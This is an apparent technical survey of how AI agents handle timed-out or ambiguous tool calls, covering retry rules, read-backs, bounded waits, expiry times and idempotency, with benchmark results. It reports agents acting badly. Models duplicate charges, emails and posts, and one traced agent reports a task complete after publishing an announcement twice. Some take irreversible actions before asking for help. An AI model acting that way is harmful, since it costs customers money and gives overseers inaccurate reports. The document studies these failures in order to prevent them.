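Both benchmarks deliberately inject faults, many of which make a careless retry harmful. Retrying is often safer after ordinary failures. Amazon's engineers find that trying the same request again often works, because their systems tend to fail briefly or for only some requests. AWS's *Retries* gives examples such as a dropped connection or a host that is briefly unhealthy. An agent that gave up after each of these would needlessly let subscriptions lapse. In LIMBO, when a write returned a timeout or server error and had never executed, agents finished the task in 99% of episodes and caused duplicates in only 0.6%.

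Retrying is easiest to justify for reads, since looking at a list of charges twice does no harm. But even then, the harness may not need to retry. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents up to two automatic retries after certain failures. In one test, the environment where the agents ran commands failed twice and then recovered. Agents without automatic retries recovered in all 102 runs, so the retries could not improve the recovery rate.

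Retrying a write is safe when the repeat cannot add a second effect. For example, setting a subscription's end date to 31 December twice leaves the same date as setting it once. Retrying a charge is also safe if the service definitely rejected the first attempt. Liu and colleagues count a retry as justified only if the service guarantees to recognise the idempotency key or there is proof that the first request did not execute. A timed-out email or a timed-out charge without a key meets neither condition.

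Retrying every failed action can do too much harm even when most failures are transient. Suppose that 95 of every 100 timed-out charges never went through. Retrying all 100 would collect the 95 missing payments and charge five customers twice. The same odds might be acceptable for an alert to an on-call engineer, because a second alert is a small nuisance and a missing one could prolong an outage. They are harder to justify for card payments if checking the list of charges before retrying would find most of the five that had gone through.

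## Choosing whether to retry, check, wait, ask or stop

After a charge times out, the agent can send it again, look for it in the list of charges, wait, ask a person, or stop and report that it doesn't know what happened. The best choice depends on how likely the first attempt is to have taken effect and how much harm a duplicate or a missing action would do.

### Weighing a duplicate against an omission

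Suppose that the agent can only retry or stop, and that the service does not accept idempotency keys. Retrying does harm if the first attempt took effect or still will. Stopping does harm if it never will. The agent should therefore retry only if

P(no effect, now or later) × cost of an omission > P(effect, now or later) × cost of a duplicate.

Suppose that after the renewal charge times out, there is a 30% chance that it failed, a 50% chance that it has already gone through, and a 20% chance that it will go through late. A retry would then create a duplicate 70% of the time, so it makes sense only if a missing charge does more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as much harm as a duplicate.

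The rule depends on the retry working. If the retry also times out, the agent faces the same choice again, but now two requests might take effect.

### What a check is worth

Now suppose the agent reads the list of charges before deciding. The list omits a committed charge 10% of the time, and it cannot show a charge that commits after the agent reads it.

| Outcome state | Chance before the read | Chance of an empty read in this state | Chance of this state and an empty read |
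|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Committed | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Late | 20% | 100% | 20% |

Out of every 100 cases, the read comes back empty in 55, and in 25 of those the charge exists or soon will. A retry after an empty read therefore has a 25/55, or about 45%, chance of duplicating the charge. That is lower than the original 70%, but still high even though the read finds nine out of ten committed charges, because most of the remaining risk comes from charges that commit after the read.

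In the other 45% of cases the agent finds the charge and can send the receipt. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the costs. Suppose a duplicate $1,200 charge costs $300 in refund work, fees and lost goodwill, while a missing one costs $100 because someone has to find and collect it later. For a write that adds a line to a log, suppose a duplicate costs five cents of an engineer's time and a missing line costs a dollar. A check costs ten cents. Asking a person costs $18 and always gives the right answer. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026), a benchmark of payment decisions, uses that $18 figure for handing a case to an analyst.

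| Policy | Expected cost for the $1,200 charge | Expected cost for the log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | $210.00 | $0.04 |
| Stop at once | $30.00 | $0.30 |
| Check, then retry if the read is empty | $75.10 | $0.11 |
| Check, then stop if the read is empty | $30.10 | $0.40 |
| Ask at once | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| Check, then ask if the read is empty | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The odds are the same in both columns, but the losses differ, so the agent should handle the two cases differently. For the charge, it should check the list and ask a person if it finds nothing. If nobody is available, it should leave the charge for someone to collect later, because a retry is still too risky even when the charge isn't on the list. For the log entry, it should retry without checking, since a check is more trouble than the duplicates it would prevent.

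Waiting before checking can be better still. If the agent knew that any late charge would appear in the list within ten minutes, an empty list after that wait would be much stronger evidence that the charge was absent. A renewal can usually be delayed that long. Sharma's agents often have less time, because they must ship an order within eight simulated minutes or the customer cancels. Some payments settle only after that deadline, and until they settle, there is no outcome for a query to return.

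### Guessing the odds and the prices

The expected-cost rule depends on the accuracy of its inputs. A payment company could learn from its logs how often timed-out charges actually went through, but an agent calling an unfamiliar service has no such history.

The answer depends heavily on the share of late commits. If the chance of "committed" in the example stays at 50% and the other 50% is all absent, with no late commits, a retry after an empty read has only a 9% chance of creating a duplicate. If the other 50% is instead split into 10% absent and 40% late, the chance is 82%. A developer could not discover the right split by counting empty reads, because the read comes back empty 55% of the time whatever the split.

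Rough cost estimates may be good enough for choosing between very different policies. Sharma compared nine policies under 45 combinations of the cost of goods, the dispute fee and the cost of asking a person. The full ranking stayed the same in only 20 combinations. But in all 45, one policy that took no irreversible action until an authoritative lookup confirmed the payment's outcome beat every policy without that safeguard.

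The cost assigned to each error also depends on whose losses the developer counts. A missed renewal charge costs the company money, while a duplicate charge costs the customer money, at least until the refund. A developer who counts only the company's losses will underestimate the cost of a duplicate, and the rule will recommend too many retries.

Some engineers set a default instead of estimating each case. Google's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* describes a service that launches jobs on a schedule. A job that cleans up unused data every five minutes can safely run twice or miss a turn. A newsletter should not go out twice, and a monthly payroll run should not be missed. No single rule suits all these jobs, but Google's engineers generally prefer to skip a launch rather than risk a double one, because a skip is easier to recover from. Recovery depends on someone noticing the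 skip, and the ACM Queue version of the article advises job owners to monitor their jobs.

### Retrying only with permission

The RetryBench rule from Liu and colleagues is stricter and involves neither odds nor prices. As noted earlier, it permits a retry only with a key guarantee or proof that the first request did not execute. That proof must also rule out a later commit. In their notation, a retry is admissible if

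ProtectedReplay(a, c), or Terminal(w) and EffectFree(w) for every w in W(o, c).

Here a is the proposed retry, including its key if it has one, o is what the agent has observed, and c is the tool contract. W(o, c) is the set of possible situations, or "worlds", that fit both o and c. The second condition must hold in every world, so a single world where it fails rules out the retry, even if that world has only a 1% chance of being the real one. If no world fits, the observation contradicts the contract, and the agent should treat this as an error, not as permission to retry.

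The benchmark's main situation is a timeout followed by a read that finds nothing but may be out of date. Three worlds fit this evidence. Applied to the renewal, Liu and colleagues' table of actions and worlds looks like this:

| Action | Does the rule permit this retry? | The original never ran and never will | The original will commit late | The original committed but the read is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
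| Retry with the original key | Yes | One charge | One charge | One charge |
| Retry with a different key, or none | No | One charge | Two charges | Two charges |
| Wait, or report the charge as unresolved | Not a retry | No charge, still open | One charge, still open | One charge, still open |
| Stop and report the task as complete | Not a retry | No charge, and a false report | One charge | One charge |

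If the original charge never ran, a retry without a valid key leaves exactly one charge, and a grader that looked only at the final state would mark it correct. But the agent had the same evidence in all three worlds, and in the other two the same retry would have charged the customer twice. Liu and colleagues therefore replay each decision in every world and score separately whether the evidence permitted it and how it turned out.

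An action chosen by the expected-cost rule can turn out badly without being a mistake, provided the odds were good. But a simple success rate is a poor way to find out whether they were. Sharma's benchmark contains 45 pairs of cases in which an agent must decide whether to ship goods before it knows if the customer's payment will settle. In both cases of a pair, the merchant's four systems show the same information when the agent decides, and the authoritative lookup returns "unknown", but one payment later settles and the other fails.

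One of Sharma's policies ships at the first sign of a payment. Excluding a reference policy with inside information, it ranked second only to the policy that waits for confirmation, making exactly the right decision in 65.7% of all tasks. But averaged over the pairs, it lost $253.53 per case, the worst result and slightly worse than acting at random. The policy that waits lost $103.91.

The paired score puts the gambling policy at a disadvantage because it gives settled and failed payments equal weight, although settled ones are more common. Over all tasks, which is the average a merchant would care about, the gambling policy lost $163.61 per case and came fourth of the eight policies without inside information. Waiting for confirmation lost $31.37. Gambling was therefore a bad choice even with the benchmark's own mix of settled and failed payments, despite its high success rate.

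### What each rule gets wrong

The permission rule doesn't account for the stakes. In the log example, it forbids a retry with an expected cost of four cents, so the agent must either leave the entry missing 30% of the time or spend more to find out whether it was written. The rule also doesn't determine whether the agent should wait, ask or stop once a retry is ruled out. What counts as proof depends on the tool contract, so if a service violates that contract, a retry that the rule allowed can still create a duplicate.

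The expected-cost rule takes the stakes into account, but it can justify retries that should not be made. If a retry has a 1% chance of duplicating a charge, a company that makes 10,000 such retries will charge about 100 customers twice. That may cost less than the alternatives, but the saving does not excuse the double charges if the company has promised never to make them. The rule also lets an agent justify almost any retry by assuming a favourable probability that nobody can check.

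In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine strict limits with probabilities. They first rule out any action that could cause a new violation, such as a duplicate, in any situation that fits the evidence. A retry ruled out this way stays prohibited even if the violation is unlikely. They then use probabilities to choose among the remaining actions, taking into account the fees, time and calls each requires. These actions may include a query, a wait, a safe retry, an action that offsets an earlier one, or a handoff to a person.

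In Zhu and colleagues' test of 37 simulated cases, a planner that used the probabilities to look several steps ahead safely completed 28. Three simpler policies under the same prohibitions, including one with fixed rules for checking and waiting, also safely completed 28. Stopping immediately completed only two. The planner spent 188 units in fees, compared with 192 for one of the rule-based policies, but took 9.5 seconds to compute its actions, compared with 0.14. Once dangerous retries were prohibited, knowing the exact probabilities added little. The cases were few and the researchers wrote them themselves. They also gave every policy a list of what the services might do, which a real agent would not have.

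This combination would still prohibit a duplicate log entry if the designer classed it as a violation. For everyday use, it seems better to apply the strict rule only to writes where a duplicate does real harm, such as charges and emails to customers, and to let the agent weigh the consequences for the rest. Someone who knows the service should decide in advance which writes fall under the strict rule, so that the agent cannot reclassify a charge as harmless while trying to finish a task.

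### What agents choose when the evidence is the same

Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) tested whether agents retry an action without knowing if retrying is safe. Each of its 81 software-engineering templates pairs two identical timeouts, one where the action completed and one where it didn't. According to Li, the five models in the study retried blindly about half the time unless they could query the operation's status or had a stable idempotency key. An agent that always retried would be right in only one case of each pair. The study left out partly completed actions and reads that return outdated data, so its agents faced an easier problem than many real agents do.

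*AGIBenchmark* (2026) also tested each ambiguous reply in two hidden worlds. On twelve tasks that change a system's state, agents reached the goal in 70 of 180 ordinary episodes (39%) but only 81 of 360 episodes with ambiguity (23%). The two strongest agents had the largest drops, from 11 of 12 ordinary episodes each to 11 and 12 of 24 episodes with ambiguity. We would expect roughly this result from a capable agent that does the same thing in both worlds. Agents made a checking query before repeating the call after only 60 of 310 ambiguous replies, although this count relies on tool names and may miss other ways of checking.

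One sentence in the task can change how carefully agents act. Li removed LIMBO's closing request that every action happen exactly once and reran the same episodes with six models.

| Type of fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate read can resolve it | 12% | 22% |
| Late commit | 58% | 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

In the first row, weaker models rose from 29% to 51%, while frontier models rose only from 4% to 7%. Redelivery, which gives the agent no error to react to, hardly changed. The sentence states that duplicates matter, which an agent told only to "charge the customer" has to work out for itself. It did not seem to make agents too timid. When the first attempt had never executed, they completed 98% of tasks with the sentence and 100% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

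If agents weighed consequences without being told to, they should take more care with an email, which they can't unsend, than with a database row they can delete. Li found no sign of this, but the test was inconclusive. After an ambiguous fault, agents repeated irreversible writes without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3%. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 1.6 points lower for irreversible writes to 8.5 points higher, which is too wide to show that agents treat the two alike or that they are less careful with irreversible writes.

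Agents were much more careful in Sharma's benchmark, where the goods at stake and the deadline were part of the task. Three Gemini models took an irreversible action before the payment had an outcome in only 0.4% of episodes. They used the authoritative lookup in 99.6%, although the prompt did not tell them to prefer it. They lost money more often by holding back goods they could have shipped. Each model attempted only 86 episodes, and all three came from one company, so the result mainly shows that current models can use this strategy.

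### Labels and the order of options

Liu and colleagues ran two studies of how wording affects the decision. In the first, they gave a model the original idempotency key and told it that repeating the request with this key was safe. Some versions of the prompt also included a second key that would not protect against a duplicate. Only the description of the second key changed. The tasks were to start an automated software build, open an issue, publish a release and post a review comment.

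GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the right key in all 40 decisions under every description, but GPT-5.6 Luna did so only under some descriptions.

| Description of the extra key | Retried safely | Retried with the wrong key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

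The last two descriptions caused no duplicates, but with one of them the model left almost half the tasks unresolved when a safe retry was available. Counting only duplicates would miss this. With three new phrasings of each kind, Luna retried safely in 27 of 120 decisions when the label suggested a recovery key, in 113 when the label was neutral, and in 93 when the label called the key unrelated. The names of the keys also had some effect. In the original "unrelated" version, Luna used the right key in 7 of 20 decisions when it was called key-A and in 15 of 20 when it was called key-B.

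The second study offered no key and an unreliable read, and listed the four available actions in all 24 possible orders. Models retried less often when retrying was listed first. When the prompt included the line "Evidence contract: weak", GPT-5.6 Terra retried in 38 of 48 decisions with retrying listed first and in 139 of 144 with it listed later. GPT-5.4 retried in 27 of 48 and 112 of 144. The permission rule would allow none of these retries. But the prompts did not explain that the read might be out of date or that the original might still commit, so Liu and colleagues report the effect of the order without calling the retries mistakes.

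Both studies used the same four invented tasks, wordings chosen by the researchers, and model names whose underlying versions could change. The models ran with reasoning set to "none", and waiting never gave them new information. A single decision also may not predict what a model does over a whole task, because a model that holds back once can still send a duplicate a few calls later. In a supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions, yet in LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 calls per task, it caused duplicates in 65% of late commits, though the tests also differed in other ways.

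### Asking a person, or stopping

Asking is most useful when the agent has no reliable way to find out for itself. In LIMBO, when a write had no lookup and had taken effect or later would, frontier models asked the operator in 87% of episodes and duplicated the write in 13%. When they could look up a write that had no protection against repeats, they mostly relied on the lookup, and duplicated 28% to 31% of these writes. Part of the benefit of asking came from LIMBO's reliable operator, since a real support worker who searched the same out-of-date list would do no better than the agent.

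The person may also never answer. The renewal would then remain unresolved, and the company would have interrupted someone without learning anything. When Li made the operator unresponsive, the duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% with a working operator, so agents did not generally retry more when they got no answer.

An agent also has to ask before it acts. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair the agent should go ahead, and in the other it should refuse or ask, in some cases because a tool has failed. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models were below 50%. Some agents took an irreversible step before raising the problem, such as cancelling a flight and then finding that they could not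 book a replacement. An agent that charges a customer again and then asks whether the first charge went through makes the same mistake.

The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the low scores cover many reasons for abstaining besides failed tools. The scores still suggest that skill at completing tasks is not enough, since the ability to abstain was largely independent of it.

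An agent asking for help should give more detail than "the payment failed". Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handoff list the original requests, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the work still to do, the actions still allowed, and the time and money already spent. For the renewal, the agent could write that it sent one charge of $1,200 at 14:02 and received no reply, that the list of charges was empty at 14:03, and that the charge may still go through. It should add that the customer has no receipt yet and that nobody should charge the card again until the payment company confirms that the first request can no longer go through.

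If the agent stops without asking, its report should include the same information. Liu and colleagues' table has separate rows for leaving a charge unresolved and for declaring the task complete, although both lead to the same number of charges. Unlike a false report of success, an open item gives someone a reason to look for the missing $1,200.

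## Checking and waiting before a retry

Before it sends the $1,200 charge again, the renewal agent can check whether the first one went through. A read-back is a read that checks whether an earlier write took effect. Verify-before-retry means doing a read-back after every unknown outcome and sending the write again only if the effect is missing. This works well after a lost acknowledgement, because the charge is already there to find, but it can fail badly if the first request is still on its way.

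### A check with three answers

Mansoor and colleagues put the policy into a wrapper, a layer of software that handles each tool call for the model. For the renewal charge, it would work like this:

1. The wrapper sends the charge with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply is a success or a definite failure, the wrapper returns it and stops.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper pauses and then checks the state of the service.
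4. If the charge is present, the wrapper returns a success and sends nothing more.
5. If the charge is absent, the wrapper sends it again with the same key.
6. If the check cannot tell, the wrapper goes back to step 3, up to a fixed number of rounds.

If a check can return only "present" or "absent", it has to report an empty result from an out-of-date list as "absent", and the wrapper then sends a second charge. A third result for uncertain cases lets the wrapper check again later. Checking again takes time but can't charge anyone, because the check only reads data.

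The procedure as printed can return "failure" when the charge may have gone through. This happens if the rounds run out and the check is still inconclusive. It also happens if the procedure resends the charge in the last round, because it never reads the reply to that attempt. A model that relies on this result may start a new charge or tell the customer that the payment didn't go through. A harness that adopts the procedure should read the reply to the final attempt and return "unknown" if the outcome is still unclear.

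### Checking the whole result

The check has to cover everything the call was supposed to do. One of Mansoor and colleagues' tasks is to record an invoice. A service that fails halfway might create the row and leave out the amount, and a check for the row alone would pass it. Their condition for success is therefore

the row exists, and its invoice number matches the request, and its amount matches the request.

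In the renewal, a search for any $1,200 charge to this customer might find last year's. To check reliably, the agent should look for a $1,200 charge made since it sent its request, and for the new end date.

Software can't work out these conditions from a tool's description, so someone who knows the service has to write them, and that person can easily leave something out. For example, the condition that Mansoor and colleagues print for activating a customer covers the customer's status and activation date, but the task also requires exactly one welcome message, which would need a separate check.

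A check that looks for all of a call's effects can still lead to a duplicate action if the wrapper responds to "absent" by repeating the whole call. Suppose a call charges a customer's card and then fails before moving the end date. The check returns "absent" because the date hasn't changed, so the wrapper repeats the call and, without a working idempotency key, charges the customer again. It is safer to check each effect separately and repeat only the missing ones.

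### Testing the wrapper

Mansoor and colleagues tested their wrapper in a simulator with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on the customer and invoice tasks. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed reads, partial successes and conflicts with other writers. The chance of a timeout was 5% at the lowest of three fault levels and 35% at the highest. The main comparison had 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and method. Both methods faced the same sequence of faults and could retry an operation only once.

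| Task and fault level | Success, retry only | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, retry only | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

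The wrapper reduced duplicates in all six comparisons, but with so few runs the reduction was statistically significant in only four. On the invoice task at the highest fault level, the retry-only agent reached the right final state in 96% of runs but repeated a side effect in 76%, so the success rate alone would have hidden the repeated side effects.

The gain looks larger than it would in ordinary use, because the prompt told the retry-only agent to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. A model without that instruction might have checked anyway. Li later added a similar wrapper to four models that were free to check for themselves, and it made little difference. Exactly-once success changed by no more than one percentage point for three models and rose by three points for the weakest, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash.

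The wrapper used both checks and keys, so the main comparison can't separate their effects. In a smaller test on the customer task at the medium fault level, Mansoor and colleagues tried a version that checked but never retried. It succeeded in about 80% of runs and caused duplicates in 20%, compared with about 72% and 28% for the full wrapper and 58% and 42% for the retry-only agent. The difference between the check-only version and the full wrapper may be chance, but the test showed no benefit from retrying after the check. Checking may help partly because it makes the agent resend less often.

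### Why checking alone cannot be enough

Suppose the payment service doesn't accept keys and the renewal charge has timed out. Li compares two cases. In one, the request died and will never take effect. In the other, it is slow and commits some time δ after the timeout. The agent sees only the service's replies and the results of its reads, which lag by λ. Li's Proposition 1 is that any policy certain to complete the job within a time T if the request died is also certain to create a duplicate if the request is slow and δ > T + λ.

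For example, an agent might check the list of charges one, five and ten minutes after the timeout, and resend the charge if the third check finds nothing. The list is one minute out of date, and the slow request takes 12 minutes.

| Minutes after the timeout | What the agent sees and does | Charges if the request died | Charges if the request is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives the timeout | None | None |
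| 1 | Finds an empty list | None | None |
| 5 | Finds an empty list | None | None |
| 10 | Finds an empty list, resends the charge and gets a success | One | One |
| 12 | Has already sent the receipt | One | Two |

The proof follows the table:

1. If the request died, only another request can complete the job. A policy that always completes it within T must therefore resend the charge by then.
2. Until the slow charge becomes visible, every reply and every read is the same in both worlds.
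3. The policy acts only on what it has observed, so it resends the charge in the slow world too.
4. The first request then commits as well, and the customer has paid twice.

Waiting longer prevents duplicates only of requests that finish within the wait. An agent that waits an hour will catch the 12-minute charge but will duplicate one that takes two hours. Acting at random doesn't help either. By the same reasoning, an agent that resends 80% of dead requests within T will duplicate at least 80% of requests that take longer than T.

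Li's condition on δ is also stricter than the proof requires. The agent duplicates the charge whenever the charge becomes visible after the resend, which means whenever δ + λ > T. In the example, a charge that commits after nine and a half minutes doesn't show up until ten and a half, so the agent duplicates it even though it existed at the agent's last check.

The proposition still leaves the agent some options. It can sometimes leave the job unfinished, or ask someone who can see pending requests. If the service accepts an idempotency key, the agent can use one to make repeating the request harmless. It can also rely on a guarantee about how late the original request may arrive.

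### What the models did in LIMBO

Checking helped the strongest models avoid duplicate writes when a check could reveal the completed one. After a lost acknowledgement, the six frontier models in Li's benchmark duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes, because they almost always read before they acted. Two weaker models, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, duplicated it in 18%.

The models did worse when a server error followed a completed write. The frontier models caused duplicates in 8% of these episodes, and the two weaker models did so in 47%. In one of Li's traces, GPT-5.4 mini sends an email, gets an HTTP 500 and immediately sends the email again.

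Under late commits, the frontier models' duplicate rate jumped to 56%, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Two traces of the same task show how models with similar habits could get different results. Claude Opus 5.5 publishes a product announcement on a simulated LinkedIn and gets a timeout. It lists the recent posts, doesn't find the announcement, and publishes it again. It lists the posts once more, moves on to the remaining steps, and reports the task as completed. The first post goes live 90 seconds after the original request, so the announcement appears twice. GPT-6 Astra also looks for the post after the timeout, but then asks the human operator, and the announcement appears only once.

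Li grouped the late-commit episodes by what the agent did next. In 297 episodes the agent retried the write within a minute, and 69% of these ended in a duplicate. In another 123 the agent waited at least a minute before retrying, and all of these ended in a duplicate. In the 84 episodes where the agent never retried the write, the effect occurred exactly once 99% of the time.

Nearly all of the 123 cases involved services whose reads lag behind writes, which are the hardest to check, so the cases don't show that waiting does harm. The agents had waited for the lag stated in the tool's description, but they counted from the error, whereas the lag begins only when the action takes effect.

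For example, suppose the agent emails the renewal receipt at second 0 and gets a timeout at second 30. The email actually leaves at second 90 and takes up to two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, so the agent may not find it until second 210. If the agent waits the documented two minutes from the error, it searches at second 150, finds nothing and sends a second receipt.

### When a list does worse than no list

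The frontier models tested in LIMBO duplicated unprotected writes more than twice as often when they had a list to check as when they had none. Without a list, they mostly asked the operator. The duplicate rate was only slightly lower with an up-to-date list (28%) than with a lagging one (31%).

When a list was available, the models usually checked it (in 96% of episodes if it was up to date and 89% if it lagged) and then trusted an empty result.

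Removing the list would not help an agent that has nobody to ask, and it would make lost acknowledgements much harder to resolve. It would be better for the agent to keep treating the outcome as unknown after an empty read, and to ask for help if it can't wait.

A lagging list can lead an agent to duplicate an action even when the original action completes on time. In cases where the acknowledgement was lost and the agent checked before resending, Li found a duplicate rate of 13.4% with lagging reads and 0.8% with up-to-date ones. Telling the agent about the lag helps. When Li removed all statements about how current the reads were from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate in 216 matched episodes rose from 22% to 34%.

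Real payment services have the same weakness. According to Stripe's *Search charges*, new data is normally searchable in less than a minute but can lag by up to an hour during an outage. Calls are also more likely to time out during an outage, so the search may be least reliable when the agent needs it most. A fixed wait based on the normal lag would then be far too short.

Chargebee's *Read consistency*, written for users of a subscription-billing service, warns that a list may omit a recent write and recommends retrieving the item itself. The renewal agent already has the subscription's identifier, so it can retrieve the subscription and check whether the end date moved. It may not be able to retrieve the charge, because if the service creates the charge's identifier, that identifier was in the reply that never arrived.

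One solution is to let the caller look up its own request. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed set of protocols for networks of agents, a caller that gets a timeout queries the status of the operation before it submits anything again. The query uses the original request identifier, which the caller chose before sending and so still has if the reply is lost. The query is meant to distinguish an incomplete operation from one that never started.

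But a service can't detect a request that hasn't reached it. "Not started" might mean that the network dropped the charge request or that the request is still on its way, so Proposition 1 applies here too. The answer justifies a retry only if it also guarantees that the original request can no longer commit, as "not executed" does in the authoritative lookup of Liu and colleagues' simulator. A service could provide this guarantee by rejecting any request with the old identifier from the moment it gives that answer.

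### Waiting for a known bound

An in-flight bound is a guaranteed longest time after which an unanswered request can no longer take effect. If the service guarantees a bound of Δ, counted from when the agent sent the request, and its reads lag by at most λ, then the agent should make its deciding read no earlier than

time sent + Δ + λ.

If the effect has not appeared by then, it never will. For the receipt, if the bound and the lag were two minutes each, the agent would search the Sent folder at second 240.

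Li measured how much time this takes, using software that intercepted an agent's attempts to repeat a write with an unknown outcome. The software waited until an assumed bound and any documented lag had passed, then checked for the write's effect and allowed the repeat only if the effect was missing. Li tested it with four models, first when every late write committed after 90 seconds, then when delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours. Times in the table are in simulated minutes per episode.

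| Assumed bound | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Average time | Exactly-once success, varying delay | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting software | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| 15 minutes | Not tested | Not tested | 71% | 14.3 |
| 1 hour | Not tested | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 |

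With the fixed delay, a two-minute bound almost eliminated the problem and added less than a minute to the average episode. A one-minute bound barely helped, because the write landed 30 seconds after it expired. Once the bound covered the delay, extending it added waiting time with no further benefit.

When delays varied, waiting an hour covered the delay in only 82% of the simulated cases. In the others, every agent that resent the write caused a duplicate. Li spread the delays evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the wait covers roughly another 13% of them. Going from 30 minutes to an hour gains about as much as going from one minute to two. Delays in real services may follow a different pattern, which would change the success rates.

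Better information about each request would shorten the wait but not remove it. One of Li's reference policies could see requests in flight and waited exactly as long as each one needed. It reached 99% success under the varying delays, but the average episode still took 19.5 minutes. Agents reached 94% success in 1.5 minutes when software attached an idempotency key to every write.

### Requests that expire

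An agent can't safely assume an upper bound on how long a request can take just because most requests finish quickly. Few services document such a bound, as Li notes, and none of those in LIMBO do. But a service can create one by refusing to act on a request after an expiry time. If the service hasn't acted on a charge by then, it never will, and the agent can send a new one.

Liskov, Shrira and Wroclawski (1990) describe an early way to refuse old requests in *Efficient At-Most-Once Messages Based on Synchronized Clocks*. A receiver can recognise duplicates by keeping records of the messages it has accepted, but it can't keep them all forever, and a duplicate might arrive after the receiver has deleted the matching record. In their protocol, each message carries the time the sender created it. When the receiver deletes old records, it keeps the latest timestamp among them as a cutoff. If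 it has no record for a connection, it rejects any message from that connection with a timestamp at or before the cutoff.

The receiver therefore sometimes rejects a genuine message that was merely slow. The protocol allows this so that the receiver never accepts a duplicate. Such rejections are rare if the receiver keeps its records long enough for almost every message to arrive, and Liskov (1991) suggests ten minutes as an example.

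A payment service could use a simpler and stricter rule, and refuse to commit any charge after an expiry time set in the request. If the agent's clock and the service's clock never differ by more than ε, the agent can make its deciding read at

expiry time + ε + λ.

Suppose the agent sends the charge at 14:02 with an expiry time of 14:07. The clocks agree to within a second, and the list of charges runs a minute behind. If the list is empty at 14:08:01, the charge has not gone through and never will, so the agent can send a new one. The new charge needs its own expiry time because it could time out too.

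Using expiry this way depends on accurate clocks much more than the original protocol did. In that protocol, a wrong clock could make a receiver reject or delay new messages, but could not make it accept a duplicate. If the service's clock runs ten minutes slow, the service will still accept the first charge at 14:16, long after the agent has sent the second.

Liskov describes a similar weakness in Kerberos, a system for secure connections, where a server with a slow clock may accept an expired access ticket. Clock synchronisation works only with very high probability, so Liskov recommends depending on it for speed and not for correctness where possible. Ordinary differences between clocks are small, and already in 1990 Liskov and colleagues could cite a method that usually kept them below 100 milliseconds across a wide network. A margin of a few seconds would easily cover those differences,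 but not the error when an operator sets a clock wrong by hand.

A service can avoid clocks if both sides can see the same counter. XRP Ledger's *Reliable Transaction Submission* describes this for a payment network whose servers agree on a new, numbered version of a shared ledger about every four seconds. The sender can set the highest version number in which a payment may appear. The guide recommends four more than the latest, which allows roughly 16 seconds. Without such a limit, a payment can go through at any later time. For example, one that offers too low a fee may wait until fees fall.

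To find out what happened, the sender's software looks for the payment in the versions that the network has made final. There are again three possible answers:

- **Present:** the payment is in a final version, which also records whether it succeeded.
- **Absent for good:** the network has reached the limit, and the payment is in none of the versions since the sender submitted it.
- **Cannot tell yet:** the network hasn't reached the limit, or the server that the sender is asking lacks some of the versions in between.

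If a version is missing, the sender can't accept the second answer, because the missing version could contain the payment. The sender has to either wait for the server to fill the gap or ask another server it trusts.

The service must also apply the limit at the right point. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system like email for agents in different organisations. The receiving organisation's server accepts a message only within a limited period after it was sent, but then stores it until the receiving agent comes online to read it. The agent may therefore act on the message long after the limit has passed.

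A payment service that checked the expiry time only on arrival would have the same gap. If a charge with an expiry time of 14:07 arrived at 14:06 and then sat in an internal queue until 14:20, the service would still make the charge. The service has to check the expiry time again when it commits the charge. If it passes the charge to a bank, the bank has to enforce the expiry time too.

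## Idempotency: making repetition harmless

An expiry time makes a retry safe by ruling out the first charge, while idempotency makes it safe even if the first charge went through or is still pending, because repeating the request has no further effect.

The service has to provide this protection, because the network doesn't guarantee how many copies of a request will arrive. TCP, which carries much of the web's traffic, delivers data once and in order, but only within a single connection. If the connection breaks and the client resends the charge over a new one, TCP can't recognise the copy. Brooker (2014), writing about queues meant to deliver each task exactly once, suspects that no solution covers all side effects. In Brooker's view, the simplest solution that works well in practice is to design tasks to have the same effect however many times they run.

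### What counts as idempotent

Let x be the state of the service and f the change that a request makes to it. The request is idempotent if, for every x,

f(f(x)) = f(x).

"Set the balance to 100" meets this condition, because f(x) = 100 and applying it again still gives 100. "Add 100" doesn't, because applying it once gives x + 100 and applying it twice gives x + 200.

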